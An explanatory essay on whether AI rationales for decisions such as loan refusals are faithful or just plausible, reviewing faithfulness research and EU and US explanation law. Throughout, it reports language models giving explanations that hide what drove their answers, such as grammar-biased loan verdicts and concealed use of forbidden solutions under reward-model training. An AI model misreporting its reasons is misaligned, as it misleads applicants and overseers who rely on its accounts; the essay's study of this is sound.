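# Do natural-language rationales for AI decisions give users understanding or only plausible stories?

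## Rationales, faithfulness and understanding

Many AI systems now attach a rationale to each decision, a natural-language text offered as the reason for it. A lender's system can explain a refusal in a letter, and a tool that screens job applicants can note why it passed over a résumé. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, write rationales easily, and most of these read well, but that does not show that they are true.

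Suppose a bank's system refuses an applicant who wants to repay a loan over 48 months. The bank could tell the applicant that their debts are too high for their income or that the repayment period is too long, and either reason would sound plausible. An auditor then tests counterfactuals, which are versions of the application with one or a few features changed. The system still refuses the loan when the debts are halved, but approves it when the term is cut to 18 months. Of the two reasons, only the repayment period decided the case. An applicant who was told that debts were the reason might spend a year paying them off, apply again for 48 months, and be refused again.

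Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful rationales. A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes the factors that actually produced the decision. They give the example of a judge who sees a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this situation.

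They also argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading a rationale. A person who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so people who rate explanations are rating plausibility. Researchers have to test faithfulness by experiment, using counterfactuals or a cue test, in which they plant a hint known to sway the answer and check whether the rationale mentions it. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any readable account of a large calculation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether a rationale is faithful enough for its purpose. If income also played a small part in the refusal, the letter about the repayment period is incomplete, but the applicant can still act on it.

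The two letters are invented, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a similar case in a real model. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, two versions of a loan application from a dental hygienist who wanted $3,064 for legal expenses. Both versions gave the same finances, including an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584, but one was in flawless English and the other was full of grammatical errors. The model approved the first, citing low debts and a stable profession, and rejected the second, citing too low a credit score.

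One such flip proves little, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore ran 2,191 similar pairs. Flawless English raised the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points, and where the decision changed, the model cited language quality as a reason about 1% of the time. Across loans, hiring and university admissions, most of the hidden influences they detected had modest effects of 2 to 6 points, and about a third of these effects have confidence intervals that include zero. The grammar made no difference for most applicants, and nobody can be sure that it caused this hygienist's rejection, but it did affect the overall approval rate.

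Whether a decision is correct is separate from whether its explanation is faithful. Suppose the applicant with the 48-month loan would have defaulted. The refusal was then correct, but the letter about debts is still false. Or suppose the applicant would have repaid, and the system refused only because it crudely penalizes long loans. The refusal was then a mistake, but the letter about the repayment period explains it faithfully. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model's wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation, and that a convincing explanation can be unfaithful. A faithful account of a bad decision is arguably the most useful kind, because it gives the applicant something to object to.

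### How systems produce rationales

How much a rationale can reveal depends on when the model writes it and what information it has to go on.

A model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer, as the models did in the loan experiment. The model processes this text when it generates the answer, so the text can help produce the decision and may change it. Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden hiring biases of 3 to 5 points, against 6 to 12 in an earlier study of the same résumés, which fits the earlier study's finding that reasoning first reduces the bias. But the model also processes the whole application, so details in it can influence the answer without passing through the written reasoning. In the hygienist's case, the ungrammatical sentences were in the input throughout and could affect both the reasoning and the verdict.

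A model can also answer first and explain afterwards. A rationale that a model writes after a decision is called post-hoc, whether or not the same model made the decision. A model's explanation of its own decision, whether written before or after it, is called a self-explanation. A self-explanation written after the answer cannot have shaped it. The model has the request, the answer and whatever it learned in training about how it tends to answer, but no readable record of the calculation that produced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations amount to introspection, because the same process generates both the prediction and the explanation, and it has no separate information about how the prediction came about.

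Some evidence, however, suggests that a model's explanations draw on some self-knowledge that an outsider lacks. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave observers (themselves language models) an explanation of one answer and asked them to predict the model's answers to similar questions. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. The models sometimes explained before answering and sometimes after, so this is not purely evidence about post-hoc text. A model's explanations could also describe its general behavior fairly well and still misreport what determined a particular answer.

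In the third arrangement, one system makes the decision and another writes the rationale. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied refusal letters of this type in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. The decision comes from a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees and cannot write text. A method called SHAP scores how far each feature pushed the prediction towards or away from refusal. A language model then writes the letter from the applicant's details, typical values among accepted applicants, the predicted risk, the cut-off for refusal and the three features with the largest scores. This model took no part in the decision and has no other information about the applicant's case.

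Some models contradicted the record even when they were given it. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the typical error a plausible falsehood. Most often, the model presented a feature that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this with 3% of favourable features, and the two small models in the study did it with 51% to 59%. In one dataset of German loans from the 1970s, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, which sounds wrong, and the small model GPT-4o-mini never described it correctly. In a school dataset, the letters explained why the system had assigned students to remedial classes. For a third of those students, all three top features pointed towards passing. Two of the models described strengths as risks, in some cases telling students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past.

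The best model's low error rate suggests that developers can largely fix the writing step. The record is harder to fix because SHAP scores are themselves an estimate, calculated after the decision by averaging each feature's contribution over many combinations of features. A letter can match the scores perfectly and still miss something about how the forest reached its result.

Routers can leave a better record. A router chooses which model handles a request, and *RouteJudge* (2026) describes its aim as a better balance between answer quality, cost and response time. Some routers compare a new request with earlier ones on which the models' performance is known. Others use a trained predictor to estimate how much each model would offer for its price. A cascade sends the request to a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only if the first answer looks doubtful. Such routers are already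 in everyday products. According to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026), its coding assistant picks a model based on the complexity of the request and which models are available. Users can hover over a response to see which model wrote it, but not why that model was chosen. Cloudflare's router scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that on the company's own benchmark, the router succeeded ten percentage points less often than Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. A user who gets a poor answer from such a system has good reason to ask whether the router chose the model because it suited the task or only because it was cheaper.

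Okamoto, Erol and Riedl (2026), in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows*, built a router called Topaz to answer that question. In its main mode, Topaz computes how well each model's skills match a task, subtracts a penalty for the model's price, and picks the model with the highest total. The weights in this calculation depend on the user's settings. Topaz records the settings, match scores, penalties and final choices in a decision log, and a language model turns the log into prose. Unlike SHAP scores, the logged match scores and penalties are the numbers the router used to compute its choice. It remains uncertain whether the prose reports them accurately.

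### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

A claim that rationales help people understand decisions is hard to test until somebody specifies what a person who understands can do.

One test of understanding is how well users can predict a system's decisions on other inputs, which researchers call simulatability. Mayne and colleagues illustrate it with two patients whose profiles differ only in age. A model diagnoses heart disease in one and not in the other, so age made the difference, and a reader of a faithful explanation should have been able to predict the change. They measure how much an explanation improves such predictions, but an explanation can also make them worse. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the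 sexes, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

Understanding can also mean that users can tell when the system is wrong. This ability matters a great deal to a doctor or loan officer who has the final say, but it is poor evidence that a rationale is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words as the supposed basis for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although every explanation they saw was false.

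For a person affected by an AI decision, understanding it mostly means knowing what to change or contest. Van den Bulck and colleagues note that the explanation is often the main resource people have for this, and the EU's AI Act gives some of them a right to one. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the term actionability for whether people can act on an explanation, and they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. But a faithful explanation may still not be actionable. A borrower who learns that the loan's duration has a SHAP value of +0.135 has accurate information but can do nothing with it. A rationale may also name something the applicant cannot change, such as age. The applicant can then only contest the decision, and needs to know that age played a part to do so.

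All of these abilities differ from the feeling of having understood. Experimenters often measure that feeling because it is easy to ask participants how well they understood. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and found such ratings in four. They warn that self-ratings capture how people experience a system, but not necessarily how they behave with it. An applicant would probably give as high a rating after reading the false letter about debts as after reading the true one about the repayment period, because the false letter is just as clear and the applicant has no reason to doubt it.

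### Trust and reliance

Trust differs from reliance in a similar way. Trust is an attitude, a person's stated willingness to depend on a system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is behaviour, whether the person follows the system's advice. The two are only loosely related. People can depend on a system they distrust because they have no alternative, or praise a system but ignore its advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

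Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition but notes that the literature has not settled on any. A looser approach to measuring appropriate reliance looks only at final decisions, which reveal little about judgement. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without having told good advice from bad. A stricter approach asks people to decide before they see the advice, then checks whether those who disagree with the system switch when it is right and hold firm when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the looser approach and ten that used the stricter one, so two experiments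 that report on "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things.

Neither approach alone checks whether the rationale is correct, so an officer who follows correct advice after reading a false reason for it counts as relying appropriately. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension of the stricter approach that also records whether the explanation was correct. This matters because people seem to look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. An officer who already meant to refuse the 48-month loan would have little reason to question the letter about debts.

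## What the law requires an explanation to say

A lender can refuse a loan on sound grounds and still break the law by giving the applicant the wrong reason. Data protection law and the AI Act govern explanations in the European Union, and consumer credit law does so in the United States. All of them require some kind of explanation, but they differ in how clearly they prohibit plausible but false ones.

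### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had judged her credit standing insufficient. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, asked how the company had reached that result. The information she received suggested that her credit was good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

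CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules can apply to Dun & Bradstreet even though it only supplied the assessment and the operator refused the contract. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it.

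An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information, or at least by failing to explain properly why it could not. The decision was final but did not specify what the company had to do in practice. When CK sought to enforce it, the Administrative Court in Vienna referred that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2022. The heading of the resulting judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), lists "verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among its subjects.

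According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. A false letter cannot meet that standard because it describes a procedure the company did not apply. The bank in the earlier example would be sending such a letter if it blamed the applicant's debts when the repayment period had decided the case.

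A completely accurate explanation can fail too. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the information must relate to the individual case, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If a bank printed out every tree in a random forest, the applicant would still not know which facts had counted against them. The Court therefore wants an explanation that is both accurate and easy to follow.

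The Court suggested meeting both demands by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the same loan over 18 months, and anyone with access to the system could check this by running it again with the 18-month term.

A true counterfactual can still leave out something important. Suppose the model would have approved the dental hygienist's ungrammatical application if her credit score had been higher. The bank could truthfully tell her so without mentioning that flawless English would also have got her the loan. The Court said only that a counterfactual could be appropriate, and the press release gives no rule for choosing which changes to report.

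Companies that sell credit scores often treat their methods as trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that objects to disclosure for this reason must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This procedure could help expose false explanations, because someone outside the company sees details of the method. But it begins only after someone has asked for an explanation and the company has claimed secrecy.

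The GDPR right also applies narrowly. If a loan officer weighs the system's advice and makes a real decision, the decision is not fully automated, and the bank can argue that Article 15(1)(h) does not apply. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation in August 2026.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

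The AI Act covers some of the decisions that the GDPR misses. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that used the system, such as a bank, not on the company that built it.

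Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. The annex includes areas such as hiring and education, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

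Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually applied". A court would probably still reject a false letter, since a false account of the system's role hardly explains that role, and the Court of Justice has already read an accuracy requirement into the GDPR's similar phrase "meaningful information". A court would find it harder to reject a letter that is vague but true. The bank might write that its system produced a risk score, that an officer considered the score along with the rest of the file, and that the main concern was ability to repay. All of this could be true without telling the applicant that the 48-month term decided the outcome.

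Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, though the date from which people can use it is less clear than most summaries suggest. Many accounts report that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027. The published text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, apart from one provision on guidelines, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amending law changes no article between Articles 77 and 95, and it leaves the Act's general starting date at 2 August 2026.

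The right may still be hard to use, because many of the provisions that support it were postponed to December 2027. They include the rules in Section 1 of Chapter III that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank can argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. They also include the developer's duty, in Section 2, to give the bank the information it needs to interpret the system's output. For sixteen months, a bank might have to give applicants an explanation without the developer being required to help produce it.

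A bigger problem is that the Act may not cover older systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already on the market before the new date, the Act applies to the organisations that build or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps using an unchanged scoring system from 2025. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. The recital on this clause is mostly about developers and their products, so a court might read the exemption more narrowly and preserve the applicant's right to an explanation. For now, a borrower facing a fully automated refusal has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

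### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons given to be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

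The official commentary on the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes close to defining a faithful explanation. It requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any principal reason, and it must name the real factor even if the applicant cannot see what that factor, such as the age of their car in the commentary's example, has to do with repaying a loan. The letter that gave debts as the reason for the 48-month refusal would break this rule.

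The rule also requires lenders to take their reasons from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If an automated score leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in that score. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score neither passes nor fails the applicant and an employee decides, the reasons must come from both the factors in the score and what the employee reviewed.

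But the commentary requires very little detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A letter that gave only "repayment period" as the reason for refusing the 48-month loan would be faithful and lawful, but the applicant would have to guess whether a longer or a shorter term would help.

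The commentary also describes how a lender can select the principal reasons from a scoring system. It was plainly designed for systems that award points for each factor and add them up. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. A second method makes the same comparison with all applicants. Suppose a lender scores the 48-month application as follows, with invented numbers:

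| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment period | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Debts | 30 | 35 | 50 |

Under the first method, the repayment period is the main reason, with a shortfall of 25 points against 5 for debts. Under the second, debts are the main reason, with a shortfall of 20 points against 10 for the repayment period. Suppose the applicant missed the pass mark by 15 points, and that halving the debts would have gained 10 points while cutting the term to 18 months would have gained 25. Only the shorter term would have changed the decision, yet a lender using the second method could lawfully list debts first. When there are dozens of factors, the choice of method could also determine which ones appear in the letter, because the CFPB advises giving no more than about four reasons. A letter could therefore satisfy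 Regulation B but fail the counterfactual test that the EU court suggested.

These methods work less well for machine-learning systems, because the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. SHAP scores are a rough substitute, since they also measure each factor's contribution against a baseline. A language model that reads a whole application and writes a verdict has no table of points. If it cites a low credit score, its explanation does not establish that the score was a factor "actually considered". An average effect, such as that of grammar on approvals, does not show whether grammar was a principal reason for one applicant's refusal.

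Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors may accurately explain the score but not the refusal, and under the commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal. For example, a late payment may have lowered the applicant's score even though the lender refused the application because of the length of the loan.

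### Guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB once applied these rules directly to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own system was no defence. An endnote added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders could rely on the checklists of reasons in the regulation's sample forms only if the reasons they ticked were specific and were the principal reasons for the refusal.

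The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to reduce the burden of compliance and was cutting back its own enforcement. It also said that much past guidance went beyond the law, but did not specifically find that these two circulars did, and that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

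The binding rules still require lenders to give reasons that are specific, under the statute, and accurate, under the commentary. The appendix to Regulation B states that ticking the closest item on a sample form is not enough if that item was not the factor the lender used. A language model that picks the most familiar-sounding reason for a refusal makes much the same mistake. Current CFPB guidance no longer states that lenders must meet these requirements even when their systems are complex, but the regulation appears to contain no exception for such systems.

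Regulation B changed in July 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notice of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because it disadvantaged a protected group. This could make accurate notices more important. An immigrant rejected because of imperfect English might no longer have an effects claim under Regulation B, but the lender must still disclose language quality if it was a principal reason.

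The 2022 circular may have been replaced. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026 with nearly the same message. No known CFPB publication confirms this, and the number and content are close enough to those of the 2022 document that Liput may have confused the two. Lenders have the same duty under the regulation either way.

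### Who checks, and by what test

CK had an unusual advantage because the information she received did not fit the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a fluent letter citing a short credit history, she might have accepted it, whether or not it was true. The European rules depend heavily on people like her asking for an explanation, doubting it and complaining, and a plausible but false explanation gives them no reason to doubt or complain.

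Regulators can check without waiting for a complaint, but US supervision has shrunk. Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026) cites a report that the CFPB expected to carry out fewer than 70 examinations in 2026, all of them remotely. The agency averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024, though that category may include more than examinations. Other agencies also supervise banks. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Such a review could include comparing letters with the systems behind them, but it may not.

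An examiner who did compare them would have to devise much of the test. The EU court's suggestion implies changing an applicant's data and running the system again, while the US commentary implies comparing the applicant's points with an average. Neither specifies how to handle a model that gives different answers to the same application, how many letters to sample, or what error rate is acceptable. Even at the error rate of the best model in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, a bank that sent 100,000 letters could mislead thousands of applicants.

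### Which rules would reach a router

Most routing decisions fall outside all of these rules. A coding assistant that sends a question to a cheaper model is not refusing credit or making a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The user may get a worse answer but has no right under these laws to know why the router chose that model.

The legal position changes if the router is part of a system that makes a serious decision. Suppose a bank's router sends loan applications it classes as simple to a cheaper model, which refuses more people than the bank's stronger model. Under the GDPR, an applicant could argue that the routing was part of the procedure "actually applied", especially if the router used their personal data and the stronger model would have approved them. Article 86 of the AI Act could also cover the routing as part of the AI system's role in the decision, although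 choosing between models does not by itself make a router high-risk.

Regulation B would probably require the bank to explain less. Choosing a model is not a refusal of credit, and under the commentary the reasons come from the stage that the applicant failed, which here is the cheap model's assessment. The bank could send a letter that accurately reported that model's reasons without mentioning that another model might have approved the loan.

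A company that volunteers a false reason for a routing choice may face a different kind of law. According to the Federal Register notice, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has broad authority over unfair and deceptive practices. If a service told paying customers that it had picked a model for its skill when it had picked the model for its price, the agency could treat the statement as deceptive. The company could avoid that risk by giving no reason.

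## Arguments for and against expecting rationales to be faithful

A language model may be unable to give the real reasons for a decision even when the law requires them. There are general arguments for and against expecting faithful rationales, and most hold only under certain conditions.

### What training rewards

Language models learn to explain from text that people wrote, and then from ratings of their own answers. Neither the writers nor the raters know what happens inside the model when it reaches a decision. Training therefore rewards explanations that convince people, whether or not they are true. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) makes a version of this argument and warns that the demand for user-friendly products may be making explanations less faithful.

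Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested the argument on two small Llama models. They gave each model an algebra problem and a "math book" that contained the problem's solution, and told the model not to use the solutions. For comparison, they swapped in the solution to an unrelated problem. Llama 3.1 8B did 18.1 percentage points better with the right solution in the book, but the share of responses in which the model mentioned using it differed by only 1.6 points.

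The model already failed to disclose its source before any further training. Ferreira and colleagues then added a reward model, which replaces a human rater and scores responses from their text alone. On average, correct answers scored lower if they disclosed using the forbidden solution. In a second task, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun for someone such as a toolmaker without relying on stereotypes. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of 16 responses, stereotyped choices rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while disclosures that the profession had influenced the choice rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The researchers also trained models on the reward model's preferences. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden information then had a larger effect on the answers, while disclosures increased by less or fell.

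These tasks gave the model an incentive to hide the real reason for its decision. A model that refuses a loan because of the repayment period has no such incentive, since its actual reason is an acceptable one. More plausible explanations also need not be less faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models with more plausible explanations tended to have more faithful ones, though it compared only a few models and used GPT-4o to judge plausibility.

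Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. When Ferreira and colleagues showed the reward model whether removing the forbidden information changed the answer, misleading explanations became less common. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model's own decisions, so developers cannot prepare correct explanations once and reuse them as the model changes. This makes training for faithfulness harder than ordinary training. The training argument is a good reason not to assume that a rationale is faithful, but it does not show that any particular one is false.

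### How much a short text can hold

A refusal letter of perhaps a hundred words must leave out almost all of a calculation with billions of parameters.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) takes this argument further. If an explanation matched an opaque model completely, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. Rudin is mainly discussing explanations that are themselves models, built to imitate the original. If such a model agrees with the original on 90% of decisions, it misdescribes the other 10%.

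A model that accurately imitates another model's predictions can still produce false reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could use race to reproduce most of the predictions and produce the explanation, "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts, and concluded that the tool depended on race.

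But a rationale can leave things out without saying anything false. The letter about the 48-month term omits nearly everything the system computed, yet an auditor can confirm that a shorter term reverses the decision. One sentence can explain a decision accurately if a single factor was decisive, but if a refusal resulted from hundreds of small contributions, any short list of reasons will make a few of them look more important than they were.

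*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the factors that an explanation implies were influential with those that really were. A short explanation can be faithful under this definition, but not if it names a factor that had no influence or implies that an important one had none.

An explanation can also omit so much that it explains nothing. Rudin shows two heat maps of the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier relied on. One is supposed to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute", but they look nearly the same.

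Rudin proposes using interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly, for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that these models are usually not much less accurate than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. A loan form with income, debts and repayment period contains the same kind of data, so a bank that uses an opaque model to assess it should have to show what it gains by doing so. The case for interpretable models is weaker for tasks such as reading free text, where a short set of rules may not be enough.

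### Written steps that do real work

For some tasks, a model's written reasoning has to be part of what produces the answer. If a model can multiply two long numbers only when it writes out the intermediate products, those written steps must be contributing to the result, and a reader who follows them sees part of the actual calculation.

Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways to check whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. Researchers can cut the chain of thought off partway and ask for the answer, or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer regardless, the answer probably did not depend on the text.

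The argument applies only when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer. A model can approve or refuse a loan without writing anything first, so its written reasoning about the loan may be unnecessary. Even in mathematics, the steps are necessary only if the model has no shortcut. If the solution is in the math book, a model could copy the answer and still write out a derivation. Text that does contribute to a decision can also leave out other influences, as the dental hygienist's rejection may have left out grammar.

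Written reasoning can change a model's decision, so Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a researcher who asks for an explanation may no longer be studying the decision the model would have made without one. A bank could avoid this problem by always requesting the explanation in the same way, including when it tests the system.

### Self-knowledge in models and people

A model might also explain itself well because it can draw on internal calculations that an outsider could not reliably work out from its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the privileged access hypothesis.

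Evidence is mixed on whether a model has an advantage over other models in explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found this advantage in models trained to describe their own workings, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none in models trained to predict their own behaviour. Where the advantage exists, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes it to architecture, because a model can process its own internal representations without translating them from another model's format. The paper argues that this is not introspection in the psychological sense. For a borrower, it matters more whether the explanation uses the model's information about itself at all. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* reports that some fine-tuned models correctly identified the factors that influenced their decisions but struggled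 to mention them in their explanations.

People's explanations of their own choices can be wrong too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers posed as consumer surveyors and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

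Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, without any memory of what caused it. In another study, participants read a job application and rated the applicant, then reported how details such as her looks or a spilled cup of coffee had affected their ratings. Their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the application. Both groups were almost exactly right about the intelligence ratings, because common beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent happened to be correct. But the participants' reports of what affected how much they liked the applicant did not match the real influences at all.

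A main reply to the stocking study is that the shoppers may have been telling the truth. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop an argument they credit to Smith and Miller (1978). Suppose shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the last. Because the pairs were identical, they would end up with the one on the far right. Position would have affected the order of the comparisons, but the shoppers would still have chosen on quality. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review adds that identical stockings gave people no good reason to report, so the study provides little evidence about cases in which people do have one.

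In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, then report how much each of nine features had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices were less accurate, even though they were paid for accuracy. People can evidently know a good deal about how they choose, at least when the features are laid out and they have been told to be attentive.

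None of this shows how accurately language models can report the causes of their own decisions, but the reply to the stocking study suggests another reading of the hygienist's rejection. The ungrammatical writing may have made the model judge her credit score more harshly. "Credit score too low" would then be a true report of the final step, but it would omit why the same score was good enough in the other version of her application, which is what she would most need to know to challenge the decision.

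### Justifications that readers can check

Users may only need to know whether a decision is justified, not what caused it. The commentary on Newell and Shanks mentions philosophers, including Simon Blackburn and John McDowell, who hold that explaining an action by a person's beliefs and desires differs from explaining what caused it. By analogy, a rationale could succeed by giving good reasons for a decision, even if those reasons did not cause it.

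A reader can check a mathematical rationale without knowing how the model reached its answer. If a model says that the solution to 2x + 5 = 15 is x = 5, the reader can put 5 back into the equation and confirm it. A proof is valid if each step follows, even if the model guessed the result first and found the steps later. Similarly, if a model says that a regulation requires lenders to give specific reasons, the reader can look up the regulation.

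It fails for the hygienist's loan, because her finances could reasonably justify either approval or denial. She could confirm her credit score and still not learn that her English might have affected the decision.

A lender could discriminate without making any false statements about anyone's finances. Suppose it refuses immigrants with a score of 584 and approves other applicants with the same score. Each immigrant receives a letter that accurately cites a low score but doesn't reveal that others were approved with it. The fairness of a refusal depends partly on how the lender treats similar applicants, so nobody can check it from one letter. Matton found that language models' explanations sometimes hid the influence of social bias on their answers.

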